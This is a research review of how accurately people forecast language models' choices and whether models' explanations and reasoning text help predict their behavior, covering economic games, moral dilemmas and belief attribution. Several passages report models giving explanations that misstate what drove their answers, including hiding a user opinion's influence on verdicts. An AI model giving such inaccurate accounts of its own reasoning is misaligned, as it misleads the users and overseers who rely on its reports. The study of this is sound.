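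Across the three models and nine problems, people's predictions were closer to the human average than to the model's choices in 22 of 27 cases. Anthropomorphic projection was thus common, but it varied by model. The predictions were generally closer to the smaller models' choices than to the larger models' choices.

Assuming a model is rational would not have corrected the forecasts. Each token staked in the first bet returns 1.05 tokens on average, so a player who wants the most tokens and doesn't mind risk should stake all 100. Gemini 1.5 Pro did, but GPT-4o staked 12.

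All four models are old, and the main results come from GPT-4o, which the researchers prompted to give its choice as the first token, without reasoning. They computed its average choice from the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Many current models reason before they answer, which could change both their choices and the size of the gap. He and colleagues write that future models may come closer to what people expect. They think self-projection will last longer, because people with different tastes can make different forecasts about the same model whatever it chooses.

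### Using one's own choice as a forecast

To measure self-projection, the researchers fitted a line for each problem $j$:

$$P_{ij}=\alpha_j+\rho_j X_{ij}+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

$P_{ij}$ is participant $i$'s prediction, $X_{ij}$ is how far that participant's own choice was above or below the human average, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the residual. If predictions were unrelated to people's own choices, the slope $\rho_j$ would be zero. It was 0.15 in the prisoner's dilemma and between 0.35 and 0.49 in the other eight problems. In the dictator game with 100 tokens, participants who gave 10 tokens more predicted that the chatbot would give about 3.5 tokens more. People who cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma predicted a cooperation rate 15 percentage points higher than defectors did.

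Everyone was predicting the same number, so these differences meant that some predictions were wrong. The cause might still have been trivial, since participants had typed in their own choices a few minutes earlier and some may have repeated those numbers from memory.

The 200-token dictator game tested this, because participants had never played it themselves. Those who gave 10 more tokens in the 100-token game predicted that the chatbot would give about 8.5 more in the 200-token game. Choices in the four dictator games each explained between 11% and 18% of the variation in these predictions, while choices in the two bets explained less than 4%. If participants who gave more simply tended to type large numbers, that should have shown up in the bets as well. The test does not rule out every kind of anchoring, because someone who remembered giving 30 out of 100 tokens could have doubled that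 number to make their prediction.

He and colleagues combine the two errors in one formula. If $a_i$ is a person's own choice, $\bar a$ the average human choice and $b$ the gap between the model and that average, the person expects the model to choose

$$\rho\,a_i+(1-\rho)\,\bar a+r\,b$$

where $r$ is the quantity that relative prediction accuracy estimates. With the values from the 100-token game ($\rho$ = 0.35, $r$ = 0.20), someone who would give 50 tokens expects about 40 from the model, and someone who would give nothing expects about 22. Their self-projection pulls in opposite directions and cancels out in the group average, but both underestimate the model's generosity.

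### Forecasts about other people

People also project their tastes onto each other. In September 2025, He and colleagues repeated the experiment with 300 new participants, who made the same nine choices and then predicted the average choice of the other participants. Self-projection was about as strong as it had been for the chatbot. Averaged over the problems, the slope for the chatbot was 0.87 times the slope for people.

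The average forecasts, however, were far more accurate. Participants predicted that others would give 23.9 of 100 tokens, and the actual figure was 20.1. They predicted that 56% of people would cooperate, and 55% did.

The forecasts in the two experiments were very similar, although one set was about a chatbot and the other about people. In the guessing game, the average forecasts were 48.5 and 48.6. In the 100-token dictator game, the second group overestimated other people's gifts by 3.8 tokens, and the first group's forecast for the chatbot was 4.4 tokens above the human average. That forecast was slightly closer to GPT-4o's giving than the human average was, but this may reflect only a slight tendency to overestimate how much anyone gives, rather than knowledge of chatbots. The comparison is rough because the second group was older and less generous.

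People who used AI tools on more days of the week, or paid for them, did not predict GPT-4o's choices more accurately, and they did not clearly project their own choices onto it any less. This fits with ordinary chatbot use, in which few people ever see a model's average choice in a dictator game. About one in nine participants copied text from the experiment's web page, and their errors were roughly 15% smaller, possibly because some of them pasted the problems into a chatbot. People who agreed that AI decides much as humans do also had errors about 8% smaller.

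### When people hand over the decision

An inaccurate forecast does harm when someone acts on it. He and colleagues work out what would happen if people with these misperceptions could let a model choose for them. In their theory, a person can delegate the decision, spend time and effort studying the problem, or pick a default without looking into it. The loss from a choice is the square of its distance from the best choice for that person.

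Suppose everyone wants the same thing and the model's choice is always 10 units away from it. Delegating then results in a loss of 100. A person with $r$ = 0.2 expects the model to be only 2 units off, a loss of 4. They delegate whenever the effort of studying the problem exceeds 4, although studying it would be worthwhile up to an effort of 100 if the default is worse than delegating.

A better model can even leave such a person worse off. Suppose the default gives an average loss of 100 and the model is 51 units off. The person expects it to be 10.2 units off, a loss of 104, so they don't use it. The developer then reduces the model's error to 49 units. The person now expects a loss of 96 and delegates whenever studying the problem would mean a larger loss than that. Each time, they lose 2,401, when they could have kept their average loss to 100 or less without the model. Vafa and colleagues'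 imaginary user, who trusted the better model with the wrong kind of calculus, had the same problem.

Self-projection has a similar effect on people whose tastes differ from the average. With $\rho$ = 0.4, they notice only 60% of the distance between their tastes and the model's choice, and so 36% of the loss. People with very unusual tastes may do better than people with moderately unusual ones, because the mismatch is large enough that they still notice it and decide for themselves.

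The theory predicts these losses, but the experiment did not measure them because participants could not delegate anything. Real users can also tell a model what they want, in which case the argument applies to whatever they leave out.

### Models as opponents

The guessing game is useful for studying what people expect of each other because the best number to pick depends on what the other players pick. If everyone picks at random, the average is about 50 and the winning number is about 33. If everyone realizes this and picks 33, the winning number is 22, and so on down to zero. Zero is the Nash equilibrium: if everyone picks it, nobody gains by switching alone. Players who expect their opponents to reason carefully should therefore pick low numbers.

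In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played the game in groups of three for a prize of £3. They picked 29 on average against two other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. The number of students who chose zero was 3 against other students and 11 against the models. When asked why, six of the eleven wrote that the models could reason their way to zero. Four expected the models to cooperate so that everyone would share the prize, although the game offers no gain from cooperating.

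These students seem to have expected more rational play from a model than from a person, whereas He and colleagues' participants predicted that the chatbot would choose almost the same number as people did. But the experiments measured expectations differently. He and colleagues paid people for accurate forecasts, while Barak and Costa-Gomes inferred expectations from the numbers the students themselves chose. Those numbers are only indirect evidence of what the students predicted. Both models chose 50, and a student who predicted this perfectly could have won with any lower number. For example, a student who chose zero faced an average of 33.3 and a target of 22.2, which is closer to zero than to 50.

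The chatbot's opponents also differed, since GPT-4o was choosing for a user who played against a large group of people. Against people who average 51, a perfectly rational player should pick about 34, not zero. Participants predicted 49, well above that, so they cannot have expected much strategy from GPT-4o. These participants were ordinary adults, while the students mostly came from quantitative subjects and reasoned further themselves. Students who had done best in related games were overrepresented among those who chose zero against the models. People projecting their own reasoning onto the models could explain part of this difference, but not why students changed their numbers when the opponent changed.

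The results therefore conflict less than the titles suggest. Most people in both experiments expected the models to play much like people, and a minority of the students expected a reasoning machine. More than a third of the students picked higher numbers against the models than against people. The average difference is also somewhat uncertain, because students always faced the models last and may have learned from earlier rounds. Among the 54 who had practiced before the comparable game against people, the gap was only 4 points and could have been due to chance.

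Expecting more rational play is right only for some models. It was wrong for the versions of ChatGPT and Claude that the students faced, but a year later GPT-4o averaged 24, much lower than people did. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) lists another comparison in which models played the guessing game closer to equilibrium than the people in the original experiments, and one in which GPT-4 did worse than people at games that require coordination.

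A capable model can also lose to an opponent that people beat easily. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) had six models play rock-paper-scissors against simple programs. One program repeated its move after a loss and, after a win, switched to the move it had just beaten. On average, people finished 6.4 wins ahead of this program, and the models finished 6.4 wins behind it. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, finished 20 behind. Against another program with an equally simple rule, the models did better than people.

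Forecasters who rely on human behavior also have to decide which people's behavior to use. In the human study that Zheng and colleagues copied, defecting in the prisoner's dilemma paid considerably more, and players cooperated only about 10% of the time when they played each other once. Someone thinking of this game would have predicted GPT-4o's 10% almost exactly, but without a good reason to expect it.

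### Moral choices

Many people seem to expect a model to make different moral choices than they would. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett (2025) found in studies with 2,604 participants that people expect AI to make utilitarian decisions, meaning those that do the most good overall even if someone is harmed. The standard test is a runaway trolley about to kill five people. People are more willing to save the five by pulling a lever that diverts the trolley toward one person than by pushing someone off a footbridge into its path.

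Models do not fit the utilitarian stereotype well. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, gave moral dilemmas to 30 people and two models from the GPT-3.5 family. The models were no more utilitarian than the people, and the newer one was less utilitarian in dilemmas like the footbridge problem. Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, found that ChatGPT and Claude gave utilitarian answers to only some of 12 dilemmas.

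On the trolley problem itself, a model's answer depends on how the question is worded. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, reported that a reasoning model from OpenAI was much more utilitarian than GPT-4o. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated their test with four OpenAI models and several wordings. When asked "Should I pull the lever?", GPT-4o answered yes 14% of the time and mostly refused or gave no clear answer. When asked whether pulling the lever is morally permissible, it answered yes 99% of the time. Its answers to the first question also varied between runs. Nine days before the 14% result, it had answered yes 30% of the time.

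In the footbridge version of the trolley problem, GPT-4o never endorsed pushing, however the question was worded. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and o3, endorsed it 71% and 43% of the time when the prompt described the scene in full. GPT-4o-mini almost never agreed that the user should push, but answered that pushing is permissible 92% of the time. The 92% figure may not reflect a moral judgment, because on the lever version GPT-4o-mini answered yes even after Himmelreich swapped the meanings of yes and no.

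Someone who expects machines to choose whatever saves the most lives would have been right about the lever, at least under some wordings, and wrong about GPT-4o on the footbridge. For GPT-4o, asking what most people would do gives a better forecast. But these studies compare a general expectation with separate tests of models. None of them asked people to forecast a particular model's answers and then scored the forecasts, so they don't measure how far off people are.

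Current models also differ too much for a general expectation about "AI" to predict their choices well. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes a 2026 test of leading models on 100 everyday dilemmas, such as a sales executive demanding confidential customer data. Claude models refused tasks rather than lie, while xAI's Grok did almost anything users asked.

What people call right may predict a model's choices better than what people do. In *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), researchers asked models what would be right, what people would do, and what the models themselves would decide. The models predicted that people would favor loyalty in closer relationships, but the models' own decisions followed their judgments of what is right. Results from the dictator game fit this pattern. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota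 and Antoniou, 2026) describes an equal split as the social norm. People gave 27 of 100 tokens, and GPT-4o gave 49.

This rule would not have worked everywhere. Few people would call it right to betray a partner, but GPT-4o defected in nine out of ten prisoner's dilemmas. However, it was acting for a user, and the prompt gave the two moves neutral names. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) reports that models often strongly prefer fair splits of money, but that changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, significantly changes how they divide it.

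## Whether a model's explanations help people predict it

People predict one another partly from stated reasons. If a landlord says she turned away a tenant with a dog because the last dog ruined the carpet, she will probably turn away a tenant with three cats but might accept one with a goldfish. Other people can infer from her reason what her decision depended on, and so what would change it. Language models give reasons too, and a user may expect a model to act on the same reasons next time.

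A model writes an explanation the way it writes any other text, one token at a time. It can write its reasoning before the answer (chain-of-thought) or justify the answer afterwards (a post-hoc explanation). Nothing guarantees, in either case, that the stated reasons are the ones that determined the answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. They can't compare the two directly because the process is too complicated, but they can check whether the explanation helps someone predict what the model answers next.

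### Predicting the answer to a changed question

Counterfactual simulatability is how well an observer who has read a model's explanation of one answer can predict its answer to a changed question, which researchers call a counterfactual. In an example from *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a user asks a model whether dolphins swim, and it answers yes and explains that all aquatic animals swim. The user should then expect it to answer yes about starfish too. If it answers no, the explanation has misled the user, even though both answers are correct.

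In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) measured how much a model's explanations helped by comparing observers' accuracy with and without them, since observers might have predicted just as well without the explanations. In the first phase, observers saw a question, the model's yes-or-no answer, and a follow-up question, and predicted the model's answer to the follow-up. In the second, they also saw the model's explanation. In both phases, observers had to predict the model's answer even if they thought it would be wrong.

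One question was whether you could replace the pins in a bowling alley with Dustin Hoffman's Oscars, and the model answered no. The follow-up was whether you could do it if the Oscars were modified to the size, shape and weight of standard pins. In the first phase, an observer has to guess why the model answered no. The obvious guess is that the statuettes have the wrong shape and weight. The follow-up removes that obstacle, so the observer should predict yes.

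In the second phase, the observer reads that pins and Oscars differ in shape and weight, which supports this guess. But the explanation also includes two other reasons: Oscars are awards, not targets, and the game would probably damage them. These apply to modified Oscars too, so an observer who considers them more important should predict no. The prediction depends on which reason was decisive, and the model's explanation doesn't indicate this.

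### Predictions by 28 people

Hong and Roth's observers were 28 university students who volunteered, most of them frequent users of language models. They predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-ups on 50 questions from StrategyQA, a collection of yes/no questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and wrote down how they had made each prediction.

Accuracy rose from 61.4% without explanations to 63.4% with them, compared with 50% for guessing. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38. Language models wrote three of the seven follow-ups to each question, and the other four changed the original question in a set way.

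| Follow-up question | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Changes a premise, as with the Oscars | 36% | 40% |
| Adds background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces a key word | 76% | 80% |
| Changes a word like "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |

Each percentage comes from 100 predictions, so differences of a few points within a row mean little, but the differences between rows are much larger. Follow-ups in the last three rows often resembled the original question, and many participants predicted that GPT-4 would give the same answer. When the follow-up changed a premise, participants did worse than a coin toss. They may have misjudged how often a new premise would reverse GPT-4's answer, and the explanations did little to correct this.

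The participants' notes show how explanations affected individual predictions. Explanations helped when they contained a rule that also covered the follow-up. One participant read that school lunch programs serve eligible students, and inferred that GPT-4 would not consider many students guaranteed a lunch. Explanations helped less when the follow-up changed something they did not address. Sometimes a plausible detail led participants to abandon a correct prediction. After reading a comparison of mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, one participant concluded that GPT-4 would judge that police officers are in danger.

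With explanations, participants made about 14 more correct predictions out of 700 overall. The margin of error is roughly 5 percentage points in either direction, so the true benefit could be zero or moderate. The rise in confidence is much clearer, but practice may account for part of it because participants made their predictions without explanations first. Similarly, Steyvers and colleagues found that, for single answers, longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at spotting errors.

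Hong and Roth also had two language models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1, make the predictions. Explanations raised the models' accuracy far more than people's, by about 31 and 15 points on average. But the models could decline to predict, which counted as an error, while people always had to guess. For example, explanations raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on one set of follow-ups from 66% to 81%, mainly because it attempted 92% of them instead of 77%. Its accuracy on those it attempted rose only from 86% to 88%. If it had tossed a coin instead of declining, the gain would have been about 7 points. Model and human predictions agreed only about 60% of the time on the questions that both answered, so models are a poor substitute for people in this test.

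### Predictions by other models

The most favorable evidence comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), in which all the observers were language models. The researchers tested the explanations of 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. For example, a model might read a patient's age, cholesterol and type of chest pain, then answer whether the patient had heart disease and explain why. It was then asked about another patient from the same data who differed in at most two features. The study used 7,000 such pairs from seven datasets on health, business and ethics. The five observers, most of them fairly small models, predicted the second answer with and without the explanation of the first.

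An observer who is already right 90% of the time has less room to improve than one who is right 60% of the time. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible. If $A_0$ is accuracy without explanations and $A_1$ is accuracy with them, the normalized simulatability gain is

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{A_1-A_0}{1-A_0}$$

A score of 1 means explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means they made no difference, and a negative score means they made predictions worse. For GPT-5.2, explanations raised the observers' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%. The gain is 9.6 points out of a possible 27.5, or 35%.

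All 18 models had a positive score. Gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 37% after normalization. The smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, scored lowest, but beyond a modest size, larger models did not consistently do better. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, scored highest, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 28%.

Explanations helped the more accurate observers less. The three open models that served as observers improved by 11 to 12 points, while GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which were already right almost 80% of the time, improved by about 5. Without explanations, the observers wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of the cases where the answer stayed the same. Explanations reduced this to between 12% and 20%. Someone who already expected the model to repeat its answer would have gained less from them.

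In 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers were wrong after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, though some of the observers might have been wrong without them too. In one case, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue. Its explanation was that, with equal numbers on both sides, it was following a principle of not taking active measures. An observer who believed this would have predicted that the model would also continue straight if the men and women were swapped, but when the researchers swapped them, it chose to swerve.

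Explanations of moral choices were the least useful overall, with a normalized gain of 6%, compared with 43% for diagnosing diabetes. They made observers' predictions less accurate for some models, including Gemma 3 12B, whose explanations had a score of −30%.

Randomness in the models' answers explains only a small part of the remaining errors. Mayne and colleagues estimated that an observer who knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer to every question would score 78%, while the real observers scored 36%.

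### Learning about the task or about the model

An explanation can help people predict a model in two ways. It can contain information about that model in particular, for instance that it gives a patient's age more weight than their cholesterol. It can also contain general information about the task, which would help people predict any competent model, but only the first kind of information resembles learning a person's reasons for acting.

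To separate the two, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. Most of the benefit remained: the normalized gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and from 35.0% to 33.2% for the Gemma 3 models. Models' own explanations produced larger gains in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. They take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of their own decisions that outsiders lack. The advantage amounts to only about one extra correct prediction per hundred.

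The advantage matters when two models agree for different reasons. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon quit. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized the employee's short time at the company, while Claude's cited a combination of low pay, junior position, age and education. The two models disagreed about a similar employee with more education and a longer time at the company. All five observers predicted each model's answer about this second employee correctly from that model's own explanation and incorrectly from the other's.

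*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found a similar pattern in reading comprehension. Three small open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their exact answers to other questions about the same passages. Seeing the models' chain-of-thought reasoning improved GPT-5 mini's accuracy by 18 to 24 percentage points, while seeing their post-hoc explanations improved it by about 3 to 4. Reasoning by Meta's Llama 3 improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24 points and of the other two models' answers by 18 on average, so most of the improvement came from information about the passage.

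The researchers used a separate method to find the sentence in the passage that most influenced each answer. Quoting that sentence to GPT-5 mini improved its accuracy by 10 to 17 points. When another model rewrote the evidence as a smoother explanation, accuracy improved by only about 2 points.

In Mayne and colleagues' tests of the Qwen 3 models, the explanations written for users helped observers predict the models' behavior more than the chain-of-thought did. The chain-of-thought was over five times as long, which may have made the relevant points harder to find.

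All these tests use short answers. Nobody could predict the exact wording of a longer answer, so Limpijankit and colleagues had people check its content instead. GPT-4 Turbo summarized news articles and gave medical suggestions, explaining each time what it had included and why. Annotators then checked whether its responses to new inputs contained what the explanations would lead a reader to expect. The news summaries contained 81% to 89% of the expected elements, and the medical suggestions 51% to 59%. However, the study had no comparison without explanations, and anyone would expect a news summary to mention the main event even without an explanation.

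### Explanations of unexpected behavior

Users want an explanation most when a model does something strange. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) searched real conversations for such behavior and looked for its causes. An investigating model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, wrote edited versions of the prompt, and the researchers sampled 30 responses to each to see how often the behavior still occurred.

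A user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a script that contained a function called randomNum(max, min). Gemma wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, but it returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made it in 1 of 30. The names "max" and "min" had apparently led Gemma to misdescribe the range.

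Karvonen and colleagues asked two Qwen models to explain their own unexpected behavior. Five language models, acting as observers, then predicted whether particular edits would change that behavior. Reading the explanations did not make the observers more accurate than reading the conversation alone. The researchers then trained the Qwen models on tens of thousands of investigation reports to name specific causes and the edits that would reveal them. These new explanations helped the weakest observers but made the strongest, such as Claude Opus 4.8, less accurate. The trained models named causes confidently but were often wrong, and the strongest observers could already predict fairly well from the conversation.

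Karvonen and colleagues got better results from a simpler kind of training, in which the same models learned to answer yes or no to whether a given edit would change their behavior. The models became about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8. But in another test with two small models, each learned to predict the other as well as it predicted itself. The researchers thus found no sign of the small self-knowledge advantage that Mayne and colleagues reported, though an advantage of that size could be hard to detect.

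In another test, the Qwen models were asked to judge whether someone in an online post had behaved badly, after the user had given their own opinion. The user's opinion changed the model's verdict in half of the cases and made no difference to it in the other half. Before training, the models almost never mentioned the opinion when asked to explain their verdicts. Claude Opus 4.8, when asked to explain the Qwen models' verdicts, always attributed them to the opinion. Neither model's explanations could therefore help anyone tell which verdicts the opinion had changed.

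### Reading a model's reasoning

Many current models write a long reasoning text before they answer, full of phrases like "Hmm, let me break this down" that can make it read like a record of someone thinking. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in such a text influenced later ones.

To test whether one sentence in the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen 3 32B influenced a later one, the researchers deleted the earlier sentence, kept everything else, and had the model write the later sentence again at temperature zero. Another model rated how similar in meaning the new sentence was to the original, from 0 to 10. A rating of 2 or less counted as influence, and a rating of 8 or more counted as no influence. Each test question offered four earlier sentences, only one of which was influential.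 Participants also saw how the later sentence would begin if the influential one were missing.

In one question, a model is working out how far James runs in a week if he does three 60-meter sprints three times a week. The later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice of earlier sentence is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model instead began a sentence about what to find first. A reader would probably choose the earlier sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 meters, but deleting that sentence made no difference, presumably because the model could still get the number from the problem itself.

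The 80 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, chose the correct sentence 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The highest score was 48%. Neither experience with AI nor time spent on a question made a detectable difference. Participants did better on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning (38%) than on Qwen's (21%, below chance). On half of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, but that sentence was correct only 40% of the time (42% according to the paper's abstract).

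This is strong evidence that readers cannot trace the effect of deleting a sentence, but the effect of deletion is a narrow definition of influence. If a model can find the same number in two places, deleting either one may change nothing, even though the model uses the number. A later sentence can also change because the model takes the same steps in a different order. The problems were easy enough that both models solved all of them, and participants never had to predict an answer. Reasoning text could still help people predict answers, as it helped GPT-5 mini in Hong and Roth's reading test.

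Karvonen and colleagues describe a case in which a model's reasoning pointed to the wrong prediction. A user asked Qwen 3 8B to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model picked *Phineas and Ferb* and described it in its reasoning as a big hit, so a reader would expect it to pick the show wherever it appeared on the list. But the model picked it in all 30 responses when it was listed first and in only 4 of 30 when it was listed last.

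A person might make the same mistake, citing the show's fame when its place on the list had determined the choice. None of these studies also gave observers explanations written by people, so they don't show that models' stated reasons are less useful for prediction than people's.

### Why the results differ

The small gain for people and the larger gains for models may not conflict. Mayne and colleagues' two best observers improved by about 5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error of Hong and Roth's result for people. In the tests with two possible answers, the larger gains came from weaker observers or from counting a declined prediction as an error. GPT-5 mini gained far more from chain-of-thought in the reading test, but that test required it to predict exact answers, and the reasoning gave it information about the passage.

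The studies also differed in how they changed the questions. In Mayne and colleagues' data, only a few listed features could change, and a model's explanation usually discussed some of them. Explanations of Qwen 3 32B's answers became less useful as more features could change. Hong and Roth's follow-ups could introduce conditions that the explanation never mentioned, and in Karvonen and colleagues' conversations, almost any word could be the cause of the model's behavior.

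Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their result differs from Mayne and colleagues' because their own study covered unusual behavior and mistakes instead of routine classifications. The experiments with swapped explanations show why this could matter. If observers mostly learn from explanations how a competent model would approach the task, explanations will help those who don't already know this to predict a model that behaves as expected. They will do little for strong observers, and they may mislead anyone trying to predict a model that read only the words "max" and "min" and ignored the code.

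## Whether beliefs and desires predict what models do

Many of the forecasts described so far were poor. People may have applied folk psychology badly, for example by assuming that a model shares their tastes. Or the concepts of belief and desire may not fit language models at all, in which case even a careful forecaster who used them would fail. To find out which, researchers have to attribute beliefs to a model as carefully as they can and check how well those beliefs predict what it does.

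### When a system counts as having beliefs

According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and desires if and only if people can predict its actions well enough by assuming it has them and acts rationally on them. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) attributes the view to the philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. Dennett made a weaker claim in 1971, but by 1981 he held that anything people can predict well in this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

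Other philosophers require more than the right behavior before they attribute a belief. Suppose a user mentions her job to a chatbot, and the chatbot refers to it ten messages later. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?* that an interpretationist might already call this a belief about her job, while a representationalist would also look inside the model for a state that carries this information and helps produce the later message. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) examine both internal representations and dispositions to act. A forecaster doesn't need to settle this dispute, since both sides agree that beliefs should help predict behavior.

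Predictable behavior does not show that attributing beliefs helps to predict it. Nobody predicts a stopped clock better by supposing that it believes it is noon. In a blog post, Wilder adds that any behavior will fit some sufficiently bizarre set of beliefs and desires. A model that turns down an excellent bet, for instance, might "want" to lose. Attributing beliefs therefore makes a testable prediction only when combined with a standard for how a rational agent's beliefs, desires and actions fit together. For example, an agent that wants to win a bet should be more willing to accept it the more strongly it believes it will win.

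### The chatbot and the volleyball

One objection is that users who explain a chatbot's behavior by its beliefs are describing a mind they imagined. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argued in 2025 that the companion or assistant people seem to be talking to is an illusion, related to the one that makes Heider and Simmel's animated triangles look like characters.

Keeling and Street (2026) reply in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* by comparing a chatbot's character with Wilson, the volleyball in the film *Cast Away*. Chuck, stranded on an island, paints a face on the ball, confides in it and plans his escape with it. But the ball moves only when something pushes it, so attributing beliefs to it adds nothing to what physics already predicts. If Chuck's brother joined him and each separately predicted what Wilson would do from its beliefs, they would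 have no reason to agree, and nothing the ball did could settle who was right. A chatbot, however, responds to its users, so two people who expect it to refuse a request can both see whether it does and correct their picture of it.

Keeling and Street also have to explain why the mind would belong to the character and not to whatever plays it. They imagine two friends playing Dungeons & Dragons, one as a queen and the other as a bard. Each can predict the other's moves from what the queen or the bard wants. But someone who attributes minds only to the two players can predict the game just as well, and can also predict what happens when one of them breaks character, so there is no need to attribute minds to the queen and the bard too. Keeling and Street argue that a chatbot's character has no such player, because the underlying model has no unified psychology of its own.

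Their two-observer test is good, but they propose it as a thought experiment and report no data on whether users' predictions converge. Answering back also can't be sufficient, because ELIZA did that too, and anyone with its script could predict it better than someone who attributed beliefs to it. Keeling and Street accept a similar point about simple characters. If a user types only "You are a pirate", the instruction alone may predict the answers as well as any pirate psychology. Researchers have to measure whether beliefs predict more than simpler descriptions do.

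### Sixteen answers about one patient

Smolin and Wilder designed a test of whether a model acts as though it had degrees of belief. The model has to act without knowing a yes-or-no fact, such as whether a patient has chronic kidney disease. If it acts as though it had a degree of belief about this, all its answers about that patient should depend on the same number. An observer should be able to work out the number from some of the answers and use it to predict the others.

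The researchers used 500 cases in each of three areas:

- **Kidney disease.** The model reads a patient's age, weight, medical history and similar details, and decides whether to recommend screening.
- **Werewolf.** In this party game, players try to work out which of them are secretly werewolves. The model reads what one player knows partway through a game and decides whether to vote to eliminate another player.
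- **Social science.** The model reads about the two conditions of a survey experiment, and makes decisions that depend on which condition produced the higher average response.

For each case, a model answered 16 prompts. Three asked how likely the fact was, as a number, a range or a phrase such as "somewhat likely". One asked for a plain decision. The other twelve also asked for a decision but told the model what to aim for, in three different ways and at four levels of caution. These are the three versions for one of the levels:

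| Framing | Instruction to the model |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20% |
| Bet | Gain 4 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not |
| Costs | Missing a sick patient is 4 times as costly as screening a healthy one |

The best decisions are the same in all three. If the probability of disease is $p$, the bet gains 4 points with probability $p$ and loses 1 with probability $1-p$, so it gains points on average when $4p > 1-p$, or $p > 20\%$. The costs give the same threshold.

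### From some answers to the rest

Smolin and Wilder call the hidden number $z$. It lies between 0 and 1 and stands for the model's degree of belief. The chance that the model says yes to decision $j$ depends on $z$ as follows:

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(a_j=1\mid z)=\alpha_j+\beta_j\operatorname{logit}(z),\qquad \operatorname{logit}(z)=\ln\frac{z}{1-z}$$

The logit converts a probability into a number that can take any value, positive or negative, and is 0 at 50%. The formula assumes a minimum of rationality by keeping the slope $\beta_j$ positive, so a stronger belief can only make a yes more likely. A large slope means the model switches sharply from no to yes as the belief strengthens, and a small slope means its choices are noisy. The model is equally likely to answer yes or no when $\operatorname{logit}(z)=-\alpha_j/\beta_j$. To put $z$ on a probability scale, the researchers assume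 that the probabilities a model states vary randomly around $z$.

To illustrate a prediction with invented numbers, suppose a model's degree of belief that a patient has kidney disease is either 10% or 50%, and that both are equally likely before anyone sees its answers. Let $\alpha$ = 2 and $\beta$ = 2 for the plain screening decision, and $\alpha$ = 1 and $\beta$ = 2 for one of the bets. At a belief of 50% the logit is 0, so the chance that the model says yes to screening is $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 88%. The formula gives the other entries in the same way.

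| Degree of belief | Chance of recommending screening | Chance of accepting the bet |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 3% |
| 50% | 88% | 73% |

Before seeing any answers, an observer should give the model a 38% chance of accepting the bet, the average of 3% and 73%. The model then recommends screening. By Bayes' rule, the probability that its degree of belief is 50% rises to 0.88/(0.88 + 0.08), or about 91%. The chance that it accepts the bet rises to 0.91 × 73% + 0.09 × 3%, or about 67%. The screening decision helps the observer predict the bet because both depend on the same belief.

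In the real test, $z$ can take any value between 0 and 1. The researchers estimated the $\alpha$s and $\beta$s from roughly 320 cases per area and kept 100 others for testing. In the test cases, they inferred $z$ from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict all 13 decisions. They then inferred $z$ from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers.

### How well one number predicts

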